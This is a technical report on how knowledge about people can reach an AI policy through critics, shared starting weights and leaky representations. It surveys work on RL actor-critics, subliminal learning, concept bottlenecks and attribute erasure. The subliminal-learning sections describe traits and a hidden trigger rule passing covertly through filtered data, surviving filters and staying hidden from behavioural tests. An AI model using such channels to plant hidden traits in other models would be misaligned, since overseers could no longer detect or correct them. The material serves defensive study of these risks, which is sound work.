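In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) studied simulated robots with separate actor and critic networks. When they shrank the actor to as little as 1% of its usual number of weights, it performed worse. To test whether the data was the cause, they trained a full-sized actor on a smaller actor's data, and it did worse too. The smallest actor generally improved when it trained on a full-sized actor's data. Performance also recovered when they changed only the critics, by using the average or the higher of two value predictions instead of the lower one.

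This supports the idea that a separate critic can change an actor through the data, and it does so in a different family of algorithms. However, Mastikhina and colleagues measured performance rather than information, and swapping the data had little effect when agents learned from images. Castro also co-wrote the paper by Garcin and colleagues.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, gave the critic but not the actor a label identifying the current level. Across the 16 Procgen games, the actor's average score on unseen levels rose by 40.8%.

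They explain the effect with a small example. In an easy level, the right action earns 1 and the wrong one 0.9, while in a hard level the right action earns 0.2 and the wrong one 0. A critic that can't tell the levels apart learns to predict about 0.6 in both. The wrong action in the easy level then earns 0.3 more than expected, so training encourages it, and the right action in the hard level earns 0.4 less than expected, so training discourages it. A critic that knows the level predicts close to 1 or close to 0.2, so the wrong action in the easy level earns about 0.1 less than expected and the right action in the hard level earns about what was expected.

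So a fact available only to the critic can change what the actor learns, without the actor necessarily learning the fact. In a simplified model, Liu, Meng and colleagues prove that both critics push a given policy in the same direction on average, and that only the individual steps differ. Over a limited amount of training, those differences still lead to different policies and therefore to different data. The researchers did not measure whether the actor's features identified the level. If an actor and critic share an encoder, as they do in the researchers' simpler pole-balancing test, the label could also affect the actor through the shared layers.

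Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, found that Procgen scores can depend on whether an agent samples its actions from its policy or always takes the most probable one. In the game Miner, the same trained agents scored 5.93 on unseen levels when they sampled and 0.60 when they took the most probable action, while random play scored 1.17. Raileanu and Fergus's code samples actions by default. Keshari doesn't claim that any published number is wrong, and the issue affects comparisons of scores more than measurements of what features contain.

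### From critics to models of people

The route through collected data should also exist for human models that affect what the policy does during training. A critic always has this effect because its predictions are part of the actor's training signal. A human model has it if it supplies the reward, as in Google's recommender, or guides a search. If its predictions only go into a report for engineers, the model can't influence the policy through this route, at least until the engineers act on the report.

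Suppose a designer trains an assistant using a separate network that predicts how satisfied each user is. The assistant might learn to steer conversations towards subjects where people show their feelings clearly, because the predictor's scores are more confident on those subjects. Its training data would then contain more clues about what pleases people. Even if the policy's encoder extracted the same fraction of those clues as before, the policy would learn more about its users. No one has tested this, but it follows the same steps as the Procgen result.

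The problem is probably worse with people than with game levels, because an assistant can affect which users come back and what they reveal about themselves. A Procgen agent can't control which level comes next, and a level doesn't change in response to being played. Garcin and colleagues found that the actor retained less information about which level it was in, but this reassuring result may not carry over to information about which person an assistant is dealing with. The game agents also learned from scratch, while a human model and a policy may start from the same weights.

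In other ways the Procgen result is less worrying. Mutual information measures only whether information is present in the features, and Garcin and colleagues did not test whether the actor used its extra value information to choose actions. Knowing that reward is near is also harmless in a game. And the actor got the information from its own screens. The critic changed which screens the actor saw but, if the first explanation is right, did not pass on what it had learned. Whether that counts as a leak depends on whether the designer cares where the information came from or only whether the policy has it.

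A designer who cares about the second can't rely on the policy's features alone, because a rise in information there could come from the encoder or from the data. Measuring the information in both the features and the data, as Garcin and colleagues did, can distinguish the two sources. The designer could also train the policy on interactions that a different policy collected without the human model. This would block the data route, but the policy could no longer learn from trying its own actions, and a reward from the human model would still reach it.

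The same arrangement would allow a more precise experiment than any so far. Researchers could train several actors on one fixed set of recorded games, pairing each actor with a different critic. If the actors' features still differed in how much value information they contained, differences in the collected data could not be the cause, and implicit teaching would be the likely explanation.

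## Separate networks that start from the same weights

A company can fine-tune one copy of a pretrained network to predict people and another to act, then use the first to produce labels or training examples for the second. Even if the copies share no layers and no gradients flow between them, their common starting weights can help information pass from the first to the second.

The evidence comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. They gave a teacher language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, had it write something unrelated, such as lists of numbers, and filtered out anything that referred to the trait. A student model with the same starting weights then trained on what remained and developed the preference too. Here, the teacher would be the human model and the student would be the policy.

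### Why one small step is enough

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) sets out the core of a theorem that Cloud and colleagues proved about the simplest case. In this case, the teacher and student start from identical weights. The teacher takes one small gradient step on its own loss, which changes its weights by Δ. The student then takes one small gradient step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs.

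Let J be the table of slopes that records how much each output changes with each weight. To a first approximation, the two networks' outputs now differ by JΔ, and the student's step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's is therefore proportional to

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which is a square and can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's step made no difference to the outputs that the student copies. Otherwise the student moves partly in the teacher's direction. Since the teacher's step reduced the teacher's loss, the student's step reduces that loss too, although the student never trained on it.

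The two networks give identical outputs at the start, so any later difference must come from changes to the teacher's weights. Training removes this difference by pushing the student's weights in directions that would produce the same change in outputs, and the teacher's own weight change is one such direction.

The small network from the start of this report shows the effect. Suppose the human model and the policy are separate copies of it, both starting at w = (1, 0). One step of learning about the person moves the human model's w2 to 0.2. The policy then trains to match the human model's feature z on the input (1, 1), where the human model gives 1.2 and the policy gives 1. One step of size 0.4 raises both of the policy's weights by 0.08, so the policy now responds slightly to the cue. If the policy had trained on the input (1, 0) instead, where both copies give 1, its weights would not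 have changed.

Suppose the policy started at (1.5, 0) instead. It gives 1.5 on the input (1, 1), which is too high, so the same step lowers both weights by 0.12. Its w2 becomes −0.12, so it responds to the cue in the wrong direction. Most of the gap between the two outputs came from the different starts, not from anything the human model had learned. With enough varied inputs, even this policy would end up at (1, 0.2), because a network this small has only one way to produce those outputs, while a large network has a great many.

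The theorem covers one small step by each network. The slopes change over a long training run, and the proof doesn't guarantee that later steps still line up.

### A digit classifier that never trains on digits

Cloud and colleagues also built a version small enough to examine closely. A network takes images of handwritten digits and has ten outputs for the digits, plus a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits using only the ten digit outputs. Its extra outputs also change, because the layers beneath them change. The student starts from the teacher's original weights, receives images of random noise, and trains only to match the teacher's extra outputs.

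*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated this 100 times with three extra outputs. The students classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) includes the control with different starting weights. In its version of the experiment, a student with the teacher's starting weights reached 75%, and one with different starting weights reached 9.5%. The student reached 73% when its output heads were frozen and only the encoder learned, but did no better than an untrained network when the encoder was frozen.

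This helps explain why the starting weights matter so much. The student's loss never involves the ten digit outputs, so the weights of the head that produces them don't change. The teacher's encoder learned to work with a head that started from the same weights. The student's encoder moves in a similar direction, so it ends up with features that suit its own unchanged head. A student whose head started from different weights doesn't get this benefit.

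Kitkana and Arora also tested whether the one-step argument holds over a full training run. At each step, they compared the student's gradient with the gradient that would have improved its digit recognition. The two pointed partly in the same direction on 78% of steps, though the average overlap was tiny (a cosine of 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction). Removing the overlapping part from each step reduced accuracy to 10%, but the student still matched the extra outputs just as well as before. So the small overlap caused the transfer, at least in this network.

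Meaningless outputs on unlimited noise make an unusually open channel, however. A human model would more often supply an ordinary label on ordinary inputs. Zhang and Chen tested something closer to that. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, and then trained a student only on the teacher's outputs for digits. A very narrow network picked up the confusion at about 41% of the teacher's rate, wider ones picked up less, and two small convolutional networks picked up practically none. (The simulated quantum networks that give the paper its title passed on nearly all of it.)

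### Animals in the numbers

The effect can be very large in language models. Li and colleagues gave the 7-billion-weight model Qwen2.5 a hidden preference for cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A student trained on those lists named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of answers. The figure was 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for a student trained on an unbiased teacher's lists, so fine-tuning on numbers alone doesn't produce the preference.

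Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of the owl preference from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Later work found a little transfer between other pairs of models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared two students trained on the same million lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57–80% of answers, depending on the settings. The other student, based on Meta's Llama, named it in a few percent, up from none before training. Each setting had only one run, but smaller repeated runs showed the same gap.

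One explanation is that the preference alters the numbers through arbitrary details of the weights, which only a nearly identical network shares. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise made the transfer of the preference 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another, whereas it should have weakened the transfer if meaningful associations linked cats to certain numbers.

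In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report that an instruction to love cats acts much like a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, added to the model's internal features. The student learns a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the student's training lists prevented nearly all of the transfer. The same concept corresponds to different vectors in different models, which would explain why the effect rarely transfers between models.

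For a pretrained model, "the same starting weights" can mean either the random weights before pretraining or the finished weights after it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the two using Pythia, a family of small language models. They counted the students that came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and measured how large the gain was in those runs.

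| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Random starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared start, contrary to what the early controls suggested, but sharing the finished weights makes far more difference than any other factor in the table. Some runs also differed greatly from the averages, including one that gained 61 points although the models shared neither starting nor finished weights. The strongest transfers between different models often came after long training that had also damaged the student's general language ability.

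The pattern changed when Tang and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of on finished lists. Preferences then passed between different models about as well as between copies of one. Much of the preference was visible in the training data, because the probabilities include those for animal names. When the researchers kept only the teacher's most likely words and removed the animal names, almost nothing passed from one Pythia model to a larger one, but some of the preference still passed between copies of the same model.

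### Is it an artifact of cheap fine-tuning?

Most of these language-model experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. LoRA freezes the model's weight matrices and adds a correction to each, which is the product of two thin matrices. The rank is the width of the thin matrices, and a low rank allows only simple corrections.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues argued that the effect depends on LoRA. Before training, a Qwen model named the wolf 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving model, it did so 1% of the time at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and the preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, the effect disappeared.

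The effect also depended on context. The students had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, a short text that tells the model what it is. When Nief and colleagues left that prompt out of the test, the wolf rate never rose above about 13%. They traced most of the effect to the adapter acting on the prompt's words, especially "Qwen". Blank and colleagues independently found no effect in three models trained with full fine-tuning.

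The theorem doesn't involve adapters, and the digit networks train without them, so subliminal learning in general can't be a LoRA artifact. But the theorem doesn't predict how large the effect will be after thousands of steps, so a fully fine-tuned language model could show none without contradicting it. The original controls don't resolve this either. They varied the student's starting model, which showed that a shared start mattered but not that it was enough. Many also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI has not published.

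The strongest counterevidence is an experiment in which Tang and colleagues observed transfer in a Pythia model under full fine-tuning with the simplest form of gradient descent. This needed a much higher learning rate than usual, which may be why others missed it. Lawrence Feng had reached a similar view in a 2026 LessWrong post, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*. The Pythia model has only 160 million weights, so the result may not hold for large models. The evidence so far suggests that low-rank training makes the effect much easier to get but isn't required.

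The dispute matters less to a designer than it might seem. Adapters are a popular way to make several specialised models from one base, which is the arrangement discussed here.

The dependence on context is worrying because a model can have a trait without showing it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls down three chains of ten students, each a fresh copy of the base model trained on its predecessor's numbers. The first students mentioned owls in 56% of answers and the tenth students in 21%. Two of the chains began with teachers chosen because most of their lists passed the filter, so the preference might fade faster in other chains. Without the default system prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but a probe of their internal features still detected the trait on every question. A designer who tested only the policy's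 behaviour in one context could miss such a trait.

### Related traits and new skills

A student can pick up a different trait from the one its teacher had. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (October 2026), Zhao and Zhong measured how training on one teacher's outputs changed a student's preference for each of 30 traits of the same kind, such as 30 colours. Training on the outputs of a teacher told that its favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75% of 900 comparisons, another trait, usually a similar one, gained more than the teacher's own. These gains are relative to the student's starting preferences, so the student need not end up preferring the other trait.

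Zhao and Zhong also found that related traits tend to shift the teacher's numbers in similar ways. This doesn't fit well with Hadley and Gultepe's account, in which the link from trait to numbers is close to random, so the lists from a model that loves tigers need not resemble those from a model that loves lions. Both accounts may be partly right, since noise could strengthen a signal that also has some meaningful structure. All of Zhao and Zhong's pairs started from the same model, so their results don't show whether related traits transfer between models with different starting weights.

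A favourite colour is a long way from a model of how people err. The nearest experiments to that are in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), which tested skills and rules:

- **An unfamiliar calculation.** The teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random network. A student trained on the teacher's unrelated text explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. This worked only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities. Training on the text alone gave 0%.
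- **Counting letters.** Training on the teacher's unrelated answers raised the student's accuracy from 27% to 60%, and here ordinary text was enough. The teacher scored 95%.
- **A hidden rule.** The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on its numbers did so for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with male names.

None of these is knowledge of people. The rule about names makes a model treat prompts differently depending on who is in them, but the rule is arbitrary. Dubiński and colleagues list sycophancy among the traits that earlier studies passed on, but it is also a way of behaving rather than a prediction of what someone will do. No published experiment seems to show a student subliminally acquiring knowledge of people.

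In a simple experiment, researchers would train a teacher on records of people's mistakes, have it write unrelated text, and check whether a student trained on that text from the same base model gets better at predicting the mistakes. The letter-counting result is probably the better guide to what would happen. In that case, the base model could already count letters, though badly, and training strengthened that ability. A pretrained language model can likewise already predict people to some extent.

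### What a different start would buy, and cost

Subliminal learning requires the policy to train on the human model's outputs. If the human model supplies only a reward, the policy isn't imitating anything and the theorem doesn't apply as it stands, although the human model can still influence the policy through the reward. The risk is greatest when the human model generates examples for the policy to copy, for instance by simulating a user in conversations or drafting replies that it predicts people will like.

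Cleaning the examples is not a reliable defence. The original experiments filtered their data, and the trait still passed to the student. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that students also picked up traits from paraphrased data in many set-ups. Freezing some of the student's layers helped only partly, and freezing more of them made the student worse at learning its intended task. Liminal training, which penalises the student early in training for departing from its original behaviour, worked better in that paper. But in Kitkana and Arora's digit networks, it reduced accuracy only from 55% to 49%.

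Removing the overlapping part of each gradient did work on the digits. Kitkana and Arora caution that it requires the right answers for whatever the designer wants to keep out, which are not always available. A designer with a human model has those answers in the data that trained it. In principle, the designer could give the policy network a temporary head that predicts people, compute that head's gradient at each step, and remove the overlap from the policy's update. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would also remove some useful learning.

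Starting the two networks from different pretrained weights is simpler, and it greatly reduces transfer through finished text. It works less well if the policy trains on the human model's full probabilities, so the designer should pass on only the chosen words or labels. Fine-tuning can't create a different start, so the second network needs its own pretraining run. Pretraining is usually the most expensive part of building a language model, though the human model may work at a smaller size than the policy. Using another developer's open model is much cheaper, but the designer then depends on a predictor whose training they didn't control.

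However the designer gets the second model, its history needs checking. Tang and colleagues found that some Pythia models published as having different random starting weights did not have them, and had to retrain two models themselves.

Even if the policy and the human model start from entirely separate weights, the policy retains whatever its own pretraining taught it about people. A policy that began as a language model will have learned a lot this way, and it could have learned all of it without the human model.

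## Limiting what a representation can carry about people

An information bottleneck restricts how much information a representation can carry, or what kind, regardless of how the information got there. Stop-gradients and separate networks control the paths by which information reaches a policy, but they don't limit what its features already contain.

### The bottleneck objective

Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 2000. Training looks for a representation Z of the input X that keeps what is relevant to a task variable Y and drops the rest. One way to write this is

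maximise I(Z;Y) − β · I(Z;X),

where β is the price of each bit that Z keeps about the input.

Suppose the input to a delivery app consists of three unrelated yes-or-no facts: whether the customer likes spicy food, whether they tend to order whatever comes first, and whether it is raining. If Y is the dish the customer would enjoy most, and only the taste for spice affects it, the ideal Z is a single bit recording that taste (as long as β is below 1). Training drops the habit and the rain because encoding either would increase the penalty without improving the prediction of Y.

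But a policy is trained to earn reward. If the app earns reward for every order, information about the habit helps predict which list will lead to an order, so a bottleneck trained on reward keeps that information. An ordinary bottleneck therefore removes information about people only when that information doesn't help the policy earn reward.

A designer who wants the habit gone has to single it out. If H stands for the information about people that should stay out, the objective becomes

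maximise I(Z;Y) − λ · I(Z;H).

Nothing computed from Z alone can contain more information about H than Z does. If I(Z;H) is zero, no policy head can recover H from Z, no matter how large it is or how long it trains.

### The price of removing useful information

If the best action depends on H, removing H lowers the reward. Suppose the app can show one of two lists. Half of all customers respond to the first list and half to the second, and H records which. A customer places an order nine times in ten when shown the list they respond to, and one time in ten when shown the other. The average reward is 0.9 for a policy that has H and 0.5 for one without it.

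If training maximises reward − λ · I(Z;H), the best Z is a noisy copy of H. When the copy is wrong with probability ε, the reward is 0.9 − 0.8ε and the copy carries 1 − h(ε) bits, where h(ε) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability ε. Setting the slope to zero gives

ε = 1 / (1 + 2^(0.8/λ)).

| Penalty λ per bit | How often Z is wrong about H | Bits about H in Z | Average reward |
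|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.05 | 0.61 |

No finite λ removes H from Z completely, because when Z is almost pure noise, a slightly better copy of H raises the reward noticeably and adds almost no bits. If H had no bearing on the best action, even a tiny λ would remove it without lowering the reward.

Deleting H from the input doesn't avoid the problem, because other inputs may be correlated with it. *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (Cundy and Ermon, 2020) gives the example of an algorithm that assigns work shifts. Even without medical records, the algorithm may treat people differently according to their health, since health affects their availability and performance.

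The penalty also limits only information about how people differ. If every customer favours the first dish on a list, H is the same for everyone and Z carries zero bits about it. The policy can still learn from reward to put the most profitable dish first, and store that in its weights rather than in Z. So a bottleneck can stop a policy from tailoring its actions to one person's weakness, but not from exploiting a weakness that everybody has.

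The penalty is also hard to estimate in practice, because a designer needs examples in which H is known and must have thought of everything that belongs in H. The alternative is to list the information the representation may carry instead of the information it may not.

### Forcing a decision through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, works from such a list. One network, the concept predictor, turns the input into a few named concepts, and a second network makes the final decision from those concepts alone. To identify a bird, the first network might predict whether it has a pointed beak and a striped belly, and the second would name the species. A designer could build a household robot the same way and let its policy receive only two facts: whether a person is within reach and whether they are holding something hot.

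Two yes-or-no answers carry at most 2 bits. But a concept predictor normally outputs a probability. A probability recorded to three decimals has about 1,000 possible values, so it can carry about 10 bits, and two can carry about 20. A network can learn to respond differently to 0.912 and 0.917, which a person would read as the same answer. Researchers call the probabilities soft concepts and the rounded yes-or-no answers hard concepts.

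How much of that room gets used depends partly on training, which can take three forms:

- **Independent.** The concept predictor learns to predict the concepts, and the second network learns from their true values.
- **Sequential.** The concept predictor trains first. The second network then learns from its predictions, while the concept predictor stays fixed.
- **Joint.** Both networks train together on the sum of the task loss and a weighted concept loss.

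Under joint training, task errors change the concept predictor and can cause it to encode extra information in the decimals of its outputs. Sequential training prevents this in the same way as a stop-gradient between the two networks, so it seems like an obvious fix.

### Leaks without joint training

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that sequential training isn't enough. The researchers used images of handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The task was to say whether each digit was odd or even, but they removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Neither concept applied to any remaining digit, so a model using only the true concept labels should have been right half the time. A model trained sequentially with soft concepts was right 69% of the time.

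A classifier's probability for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else, so a 1 and a 6 can get different probabilities even though both are clearly not 4s. In this experiment, the output for "is a 4" closely followed the main direction in which the images vary, and position along that direction is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time. The information about odd and even was a by-product of learning the concepts, since the concept predictor never trained on that task and received no gradient from it. The information then reached the second network through the forward route.

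The concepts don't need to mean anything. Mahinpei and colleagues also drew random boundaries through the space of images and used the side of each boundary an image fell on as a concept. From these concepts, they then predicted whether a digit was odd or even, using the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 59% |
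| 2 | 65% | 72% |
| 10 | 73% | 83% |
| 100 | 78% | 92% |

A similar network given the whole image scored 99%. With 100 meaningless soft concepts, most of the image's useful information passed through the bottleneck.

Researchers disagree about whether the hard concepts leaked here. Mahinpei and colleagues take the second column as evidence that hard concepts can also carry more information than intended. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as only the information beyond what the true concepts contain, so a model with hard concepts and independent training cannot leak by definition. Both can be right, since the true answers to 100 arbitrary questions about an image contain a lot of information about it. A designer who wants to limit what a representation carries about people should care about the total information,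 because twenty harmless yes-or-no facts are enough, in principle, to tell a million people apart.

Another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues comes closest to the case of a hidden human bias. They generated three independent yes-or-no facts and trained a model to predict whether at least two were true. The model's bottleneck had concepts for only the first two facts. Someone who knows just those two can answer with certainty when they agree but has to guess when they differ, and so is right 75% of the time. Under joint training with a low weight on the concept loss, the model's accuracy exceeded 90%. Its numbers for the first two facts also carried information about the third, and either number alone predicted the third fact well above chance.

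Leaving the third fact off the list would not have kept it out of the policy if it were a person's weakness and reward depended on it. Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding an unlabelled slot for the missing fact, but the slot didn't reliably capture it and the labelled concepts stayed impure. In a separate test, making the concepts uncorrelated didn't help either, because uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

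### Rounding, noise and decision trees

Rounding works well against the leak in the digits experiment. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran their own version of the experiment and got 67% with soft concepts and 51% with hard ones. But rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. In one of their artificial datasets, an example had a particular label exactly when its concept was impossible to determine. A model with hard concepts scored 52% on this dataset, because rounding removed the difference between a confident yes and an even chance.

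The proposed remedy is to run the concept predictor many times with some of its neurons randomly switched off, round each answer, and average the results. Accuracy on the uncertain dataset rose to 95%, while accuracy on the digits stayed at chance. Averaging the unrounded answers instead brought the leak back. Even with rounding, the average can in principle carry extra information, because the mean of 100 rounded answers has 101 possible values, or up to 6.7 bits, although randomness makes those values much harder to use as a code. The experiments trained the concept predictor separately from the task, so they don't show whether a policy's reward could teach the predictor to put extra information in the average.

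*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) applies the information bottleneck to each concept. Standard training requires the number Z_j to encode its concept C_j but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information, in the worst case the entire input X. The paper therefore adds a penalty on I(Z_j; X | C_j), the information Z_j carries about the input beyond C_j.

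For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 for yes and −3 for no, and training penalises the squared distance from the target. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so a typical deviation of 0.1 from the target could carry less than 0.01 bits. The penalty needs no labels for H, since it discourages everything that isn't on the list. However, training also minimises the task loss, so a deviation could still persist if it increased reward enough.

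In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) confine the leak instead of removing it. They first train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, on hard concepts. Where a branch ends without settling the answer, they add another tree that can use the soft versions of the concepts on that branch. An inspector can then see which cases depend on leaked information. Applied to a policy, this method could show that the policy treats one kind of user according to information outside the list of concepts, but it wouldn't identify that information.

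### Measuring a leak

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as a model's accuracy above the best anyone could achieve from the true concepts. By that definition, leakage in Mahinpei and colleagues' digit model was 19 percentage points. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) adds concepts to a simple classifier one at a time, starting with those least related to the label. If a nearly irrelevant concept predicts the label well, information has leaked into it.

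Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure information directly. Their quantity is

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C),

where C is the true concepts, Ĉ is the predicted ones and H( ) here means uncertainty. They train one classifier on the true concepts and another on both sets, and compare how well each predicts the label. On artificial data, the estimates mostly fell when the researchers reduced the leak. A few came out negative, which is impossible for the real quantity, so small readings deserve little trust.

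Parisini and colleagues measure leakage separately for each concept, as the extra information that its predicted value carries about the label. In their experiments, accuracy was a poor guide to leakage. Two models trained on images of simple shapes both predicted the concepts and labels almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model did as well as a network trained on true concepts. The other scored 67 percentage points lower because it had relied on other information in the predictions. This second model had been trained with a tenth of the first model's weight on the concept loss. Raising that weight reduced leakage in soft models but never eliminated it, and training often failed at weights above about 10.

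These scores all measure information about the label or about other concepts. They would not detect a fact about a person that doesn't help with the current task, yet that fact could become useful if the reward later changed. A designer would do better to replace Y with H and estimate how much the predicted concepts reveal about the person beyond what the true concepts do.

A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied Parisini and colleagues' measures to four designs. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11 for leaked information about the label, and the fourth scored 0.002. But the fourth design predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so the information bypassed the bottleneck and did not need to leak through it.

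### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having, because concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice and a model restricted to an incomplete list is inaccurate. On a bird-identification task with only 22 concepts, a model without leakage scored 48%, while a model with an additional channel of 500 unlabelled numbers scored 73%.

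Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when the representation keeps everything relevant to the task that the concepts miss, and each concept stays in a known place where a person can correct it. To encourage this, training penalises errors made when all the concepts have their true values. With a strong penalty, the 73% model improved when people corrected its concepts. It also relied on nearly the same concepts as the model without leakage, sharing on average 4.3 of the five most important ones for each species.

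This argument works well for bird identification, but for an inference-only human model the first condition is the problem. If a person's bias helps with the task and isn't on the list, benign leakage requires the representation to carry it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that safety concerns, such as models exploiting unfair shortcuts, are legitimate. In the experiment, strictness lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

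### Removing an attribute with an adversary

Instead of listing what may pass, a designer can take an ordinary encoder and try to erase one attribute from it. In adversarial removal, a second head, the adversary, learns to predict the attribute H from the encoder's features. The encoder trains to help the task head and to make the adversary fail:

encoder loss = task loss − λ · (adversary's loss).

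The usual implementation reverses the adversary's gradient before it enters the encoder, so training updates the adversary to predict H better and the encoder to make that prediction worse.

This can go wrong in the one-feature network from the earlier worked example. An ordinary step on the human head's error moved w2, the weight on the cue to a person's bias, from 0 to 0.2, whereas a reversed step moves it to −0.2.

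On the cue alone, the head now predicts −0.1 instead of 0, so the adversary is further from the right answer of 1. But the feature, which previously carried no information about the cue, now encodes it with the sign flipped. A new head that multiplies z by −5 would predict exactly 1. The policy also now acts with probability 0.45 instead of 0.50. In a real system, the adversary would soon adapt, and the encoder would have to change again. Training can end with the adversary at chance while the information is still present in a form that this adversary has not learned to decode.

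Elazar and Goldberg found this in practice in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). They trained text classifiers against an adversary that tried to predict the writer's demographic attributes. By the end of training, the adversary did no better than chance on held-out text, but a new classifier trained on the encoder's outputs predicted the attributes substantially better than chance. This held across several tasks and attributes. An adversary's failure is therefore weak evidence that the encoder has removed an attribute, and a designer should at least train new classifiers after the encoder has stopped changing.

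### What LEACE guarantees

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose et al., 2023) avoids the contest by calculating the removal directly. It relies on a property of linear readers, which predict an attribute from a weighted sum of the features: if the average features are the same for every value of H, then under standard losses such as the logistic loss, no linear reader can do better than one that ignores the features.

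LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the features as little as possible. It first rescales the features so they vary equally in every direction. It then finds the directions in which the average differs with H, removes the features' variation along them, and undoes the rescaling. The calculation takes one pass over labelled data and needs no adversary. Within the population the data represents, the guarantee covers every possible linear reader.

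Nonlinear readers may still detect a trait after LEACE. Suppose a feature is always 0 for people without some bias, and is +1 or −1 equally often for people with it. The average is 0 in both groups, so LEACE does not change the feature. A reader that squares the feature identifies the bias every time, and a head with one hidden layer can learn to do that.

Even a policy with a linear head may behave differently towards the two groups. If its probability of acting is sigmoid(2 + feature), it acts 88% of the time for people without the bias. For people with the bias, the probability is 95% or 73%, which averages to 84%. The guarantee covers how well a linear reader can predict H, but a policy's actions can depend on H without the policy predicting H.

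Stronger erasure would have to remove nonlinear traces too, and the policy would then lose the full benefit of the useful information removed. In the example of the two lists, a perfect eraser would reduce the policy's reward to 0.5.

### When the reader trains for reward

Classifiers are a limited guide to what a policy would do with the same features. A classifier trained to recover H learns from the correct answers, while a policy gets only a noisy reward, so in this respect the policy is less able to extract H. But the policy can train for much longer, and if a trace of H raises reward, every update tends to strengthen the policy's use of it. Unless the encoder is frozen, the same updates can also put information about H back into the features. An eraser calculated before training would then no longer fit the features. It might also stop fitting if the policy's behaviour changed which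 people and situations it encountered.

A policy can also combine evidence over time. In the table of penalties, λ = 0.4 produced a copy of H that was wrong 20% of the time and carried 0.28 bits. If the policy has a memory and receives five such copies with independent noise, it can take the majority value and be right about H 94% of the time. A limit on each step therefore constrains the policy much less than its size suggests when an assistant talks to the same person for months.

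Some experiments have added concept bottlenecks to policies. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots to defend a goal in a game of tag. Each defender's network had to predict named facts about the attackers, including their positions, the directions they faced and their team's strategy. It then used those predictions to choose actions. The attackers were scripted, so they are only a rough substitute for people.

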